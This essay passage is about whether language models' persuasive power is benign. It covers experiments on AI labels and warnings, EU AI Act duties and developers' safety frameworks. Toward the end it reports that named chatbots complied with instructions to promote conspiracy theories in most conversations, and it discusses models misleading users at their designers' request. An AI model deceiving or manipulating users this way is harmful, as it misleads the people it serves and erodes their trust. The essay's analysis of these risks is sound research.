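Some researchers find the persuasiveness of language models reassuring. Stafford's newsletter essay *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025) points out that models persuade people mainly with evidence and arguments, as the British experiments found. On this view, a model does what a well-informed person does in conversation, but with far more people, and meat-eaters who change their minds because they have learned something true about farms are reasoning as they should.

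Stafford also expects the influence of dishonest models to be limited. People who hear one side usually hear the other as well, and the circumstances that led to their original view remain after the conversation. If models start to lie, people will learn not to trust them. Books can be full of lies too, and societies have developed ways of dealing with those lies, including journalism, fact-checking and ordinary discussion.

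The conspiracy experiments weaken this argument, because people who had just heard false claims trusted AI more afterwards. They can learn to distrust a model only if they find out that it misled them. The corrections worked well, which supports Stafford's view that people respond to evidence, but they depend on someone providing them.

The comparison with books is also limited because thousands of publishers produce books, while a few companies supply the most widely used chatbots. Costello and colleagues warn that most chatbots would comply if their designers told them to mislead people, and would probably succeed. Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this capacity. In Kalla's eight-week trial, though, covert arguments from an everyday chatbot had almost no effect.

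Even an honest chatbot could make opinions more uniform. If millions of people ask the same model whether fish matter morally and hear much the same case, their views may converge even if each conversation is fair. Convergence is welcome on facts that anyone can check but riskier on moral questions, because a shared mistake is harder to notice and fewer dissenters remain to point it out. Concern for farm animals, for example, has long been a minority view. A model that reflected majority opinion could have slowed the spread of that concern, while a model that argued for it could speed its spread before critics had found the flaws in the argument. The experiments measured changes in individuals, so they provide little evidence about whether a whole population would come to think alike.

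A chatbot can offer excellent reasons to someone who simply accepts its conclusion, as participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues seem to have done. Such deference complicates the common view, cited by El-Sayed and colleagues, that rational persuasion respects people because it appeals to their capacity to reason. Stafford's optimism applies to people who weigh the evidence, and a shift in an average rating does not show how many of them did.

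### Testing labels and warnings

One remedy is to tell people something about the AI before it tries to persuade them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on messages about policies such as pay for college athletes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning before a conversation about politics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of telling people that ChatGPT was politically biased.

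| Study | People | What they read first | Change in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | That an expert AI model wrote the message | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 | That models can be told to persuade and may select their information | −48% | −60% to −37% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | That ChatGPT is biased against their party | −28% | −40% to −16% |

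The first row expresses a difference of 0.11 points as a share of the average effect, which was 9.74 points. Of the people told that an AI or a human had written the message, 92% believed the label, but knowing the author made little difference. The label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, so labels might have a larger effect if they didn't mention expertise and the messages were worse. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), cites a study in which labels did reduce the persuasive effect. In Tomaino's live conversations, an AI label had the opposite effect.

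Orchinik and Rand went further than a label, warning participants that models can sound confident when they are wrong and can have motives other than providing accurate information. Telling some participants which side the model would take added no detectable protection. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall measurably.

The 48% figure is the average of the percentage reductions across topics. Measured in points, the average reduction was 2.06, while opinions in the unwarned groups moved by an average of 8.42 (0.50 to 16.34), which implies a reduction of only about a quarter. These two point averages weight the topics differently, and the second is very imprecise, so the warning clearly helped but "half" is a rough estimate. People also read the warning immediately before the conversation, and it might do less if they had already seen it many times. Warnings did not help at all in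 the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, where a biased writing assistant suggested text.

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also make them less likely to accept accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison used GPT-4.1 to try to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who had strongly held such a belief, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning of bias. That warning also lowered their trust in AI and made them more argumentative. A meat producer could exploit this by announcing that chatbots are biased in favour of vegans. Whether or not that was true, the announcement might make people more sceptical of accurate information from chatbots about farms.

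Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a good remedy should make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything, and they did not test their warning on helpful persuasion. An accuracy rule for the model comes closer to that aim, at least for factual questions, because it weakened the model's case for false theories but not its case against them. But the rule requires the chatbot operator's cooperation, whereas a school or public body can issue a warning without it.

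### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

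The last condition would exclude most arguments about food. If a chatbot invents a study about sows and the user buys lentils instead of pork, a significant harm to anyone is hard to identify. The case for applying the law would be stronger if invented health claims led someone with a medical condition to adopt a dangerous diet. The law therefore mainly targets harmful outcomes, while El-Sayed and colleagues would object to the deception itself.

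The Act's duties of disclosure apply more widely. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August* summarises the main ones:

- AI systems that interact directly with people must make clear that they are AI.
- Providers must make the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate identifiable as AI-generated.
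- Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or certain content on matters of public interest, must disclose this.

The European Commission (2026) states that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules. AI-written text of public interest must be disclosed as such unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An animal charity or a farmers' union could therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor had checked it.

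These duties would address the secrecy of accounts like those in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, but they do not require a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade someone or to mention what it has left out. Judging by the experiment on labels, they will inform people about the source of a message without making it much less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels can have other benefits, such as helping people decide what to read.

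The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 and separate from its newer code on labelling AI content. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code mainly covers manipulation that affects large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A popular assistant that slanted its answers for a whole country might qualify, but a chatbot that misled a few thousand shoppers about pork probably would not.

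### How AI companies treat persuasion

The leading developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require extra precautions before a model's release. They revise these frameworks often, and in 2025 they differed in how they treated persuasion.

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. It removed persuasion in the April 2025 revision, saying it would deal with it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

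Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion. The company's separate usage policy for customers forbids influence operations and deceptive interference in elections.

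A developer's formal threshold for manipulation is a poor guide to how its model responds to an ordinary request to mislead. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with the instruction to promote a theory in 88% of conversations, although Google had such a threshold. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework, yet GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97%, despite a published constitution telling it not to deceive or manipulate people. The frameworks deal with severe harm, and one person's belief in a conspiracy theory or opinion of pork falls far below that level. Someone discussing farm animals with a chatbot is therefore protected mostly by the model's everyday training and the instructions of whoever runs it.
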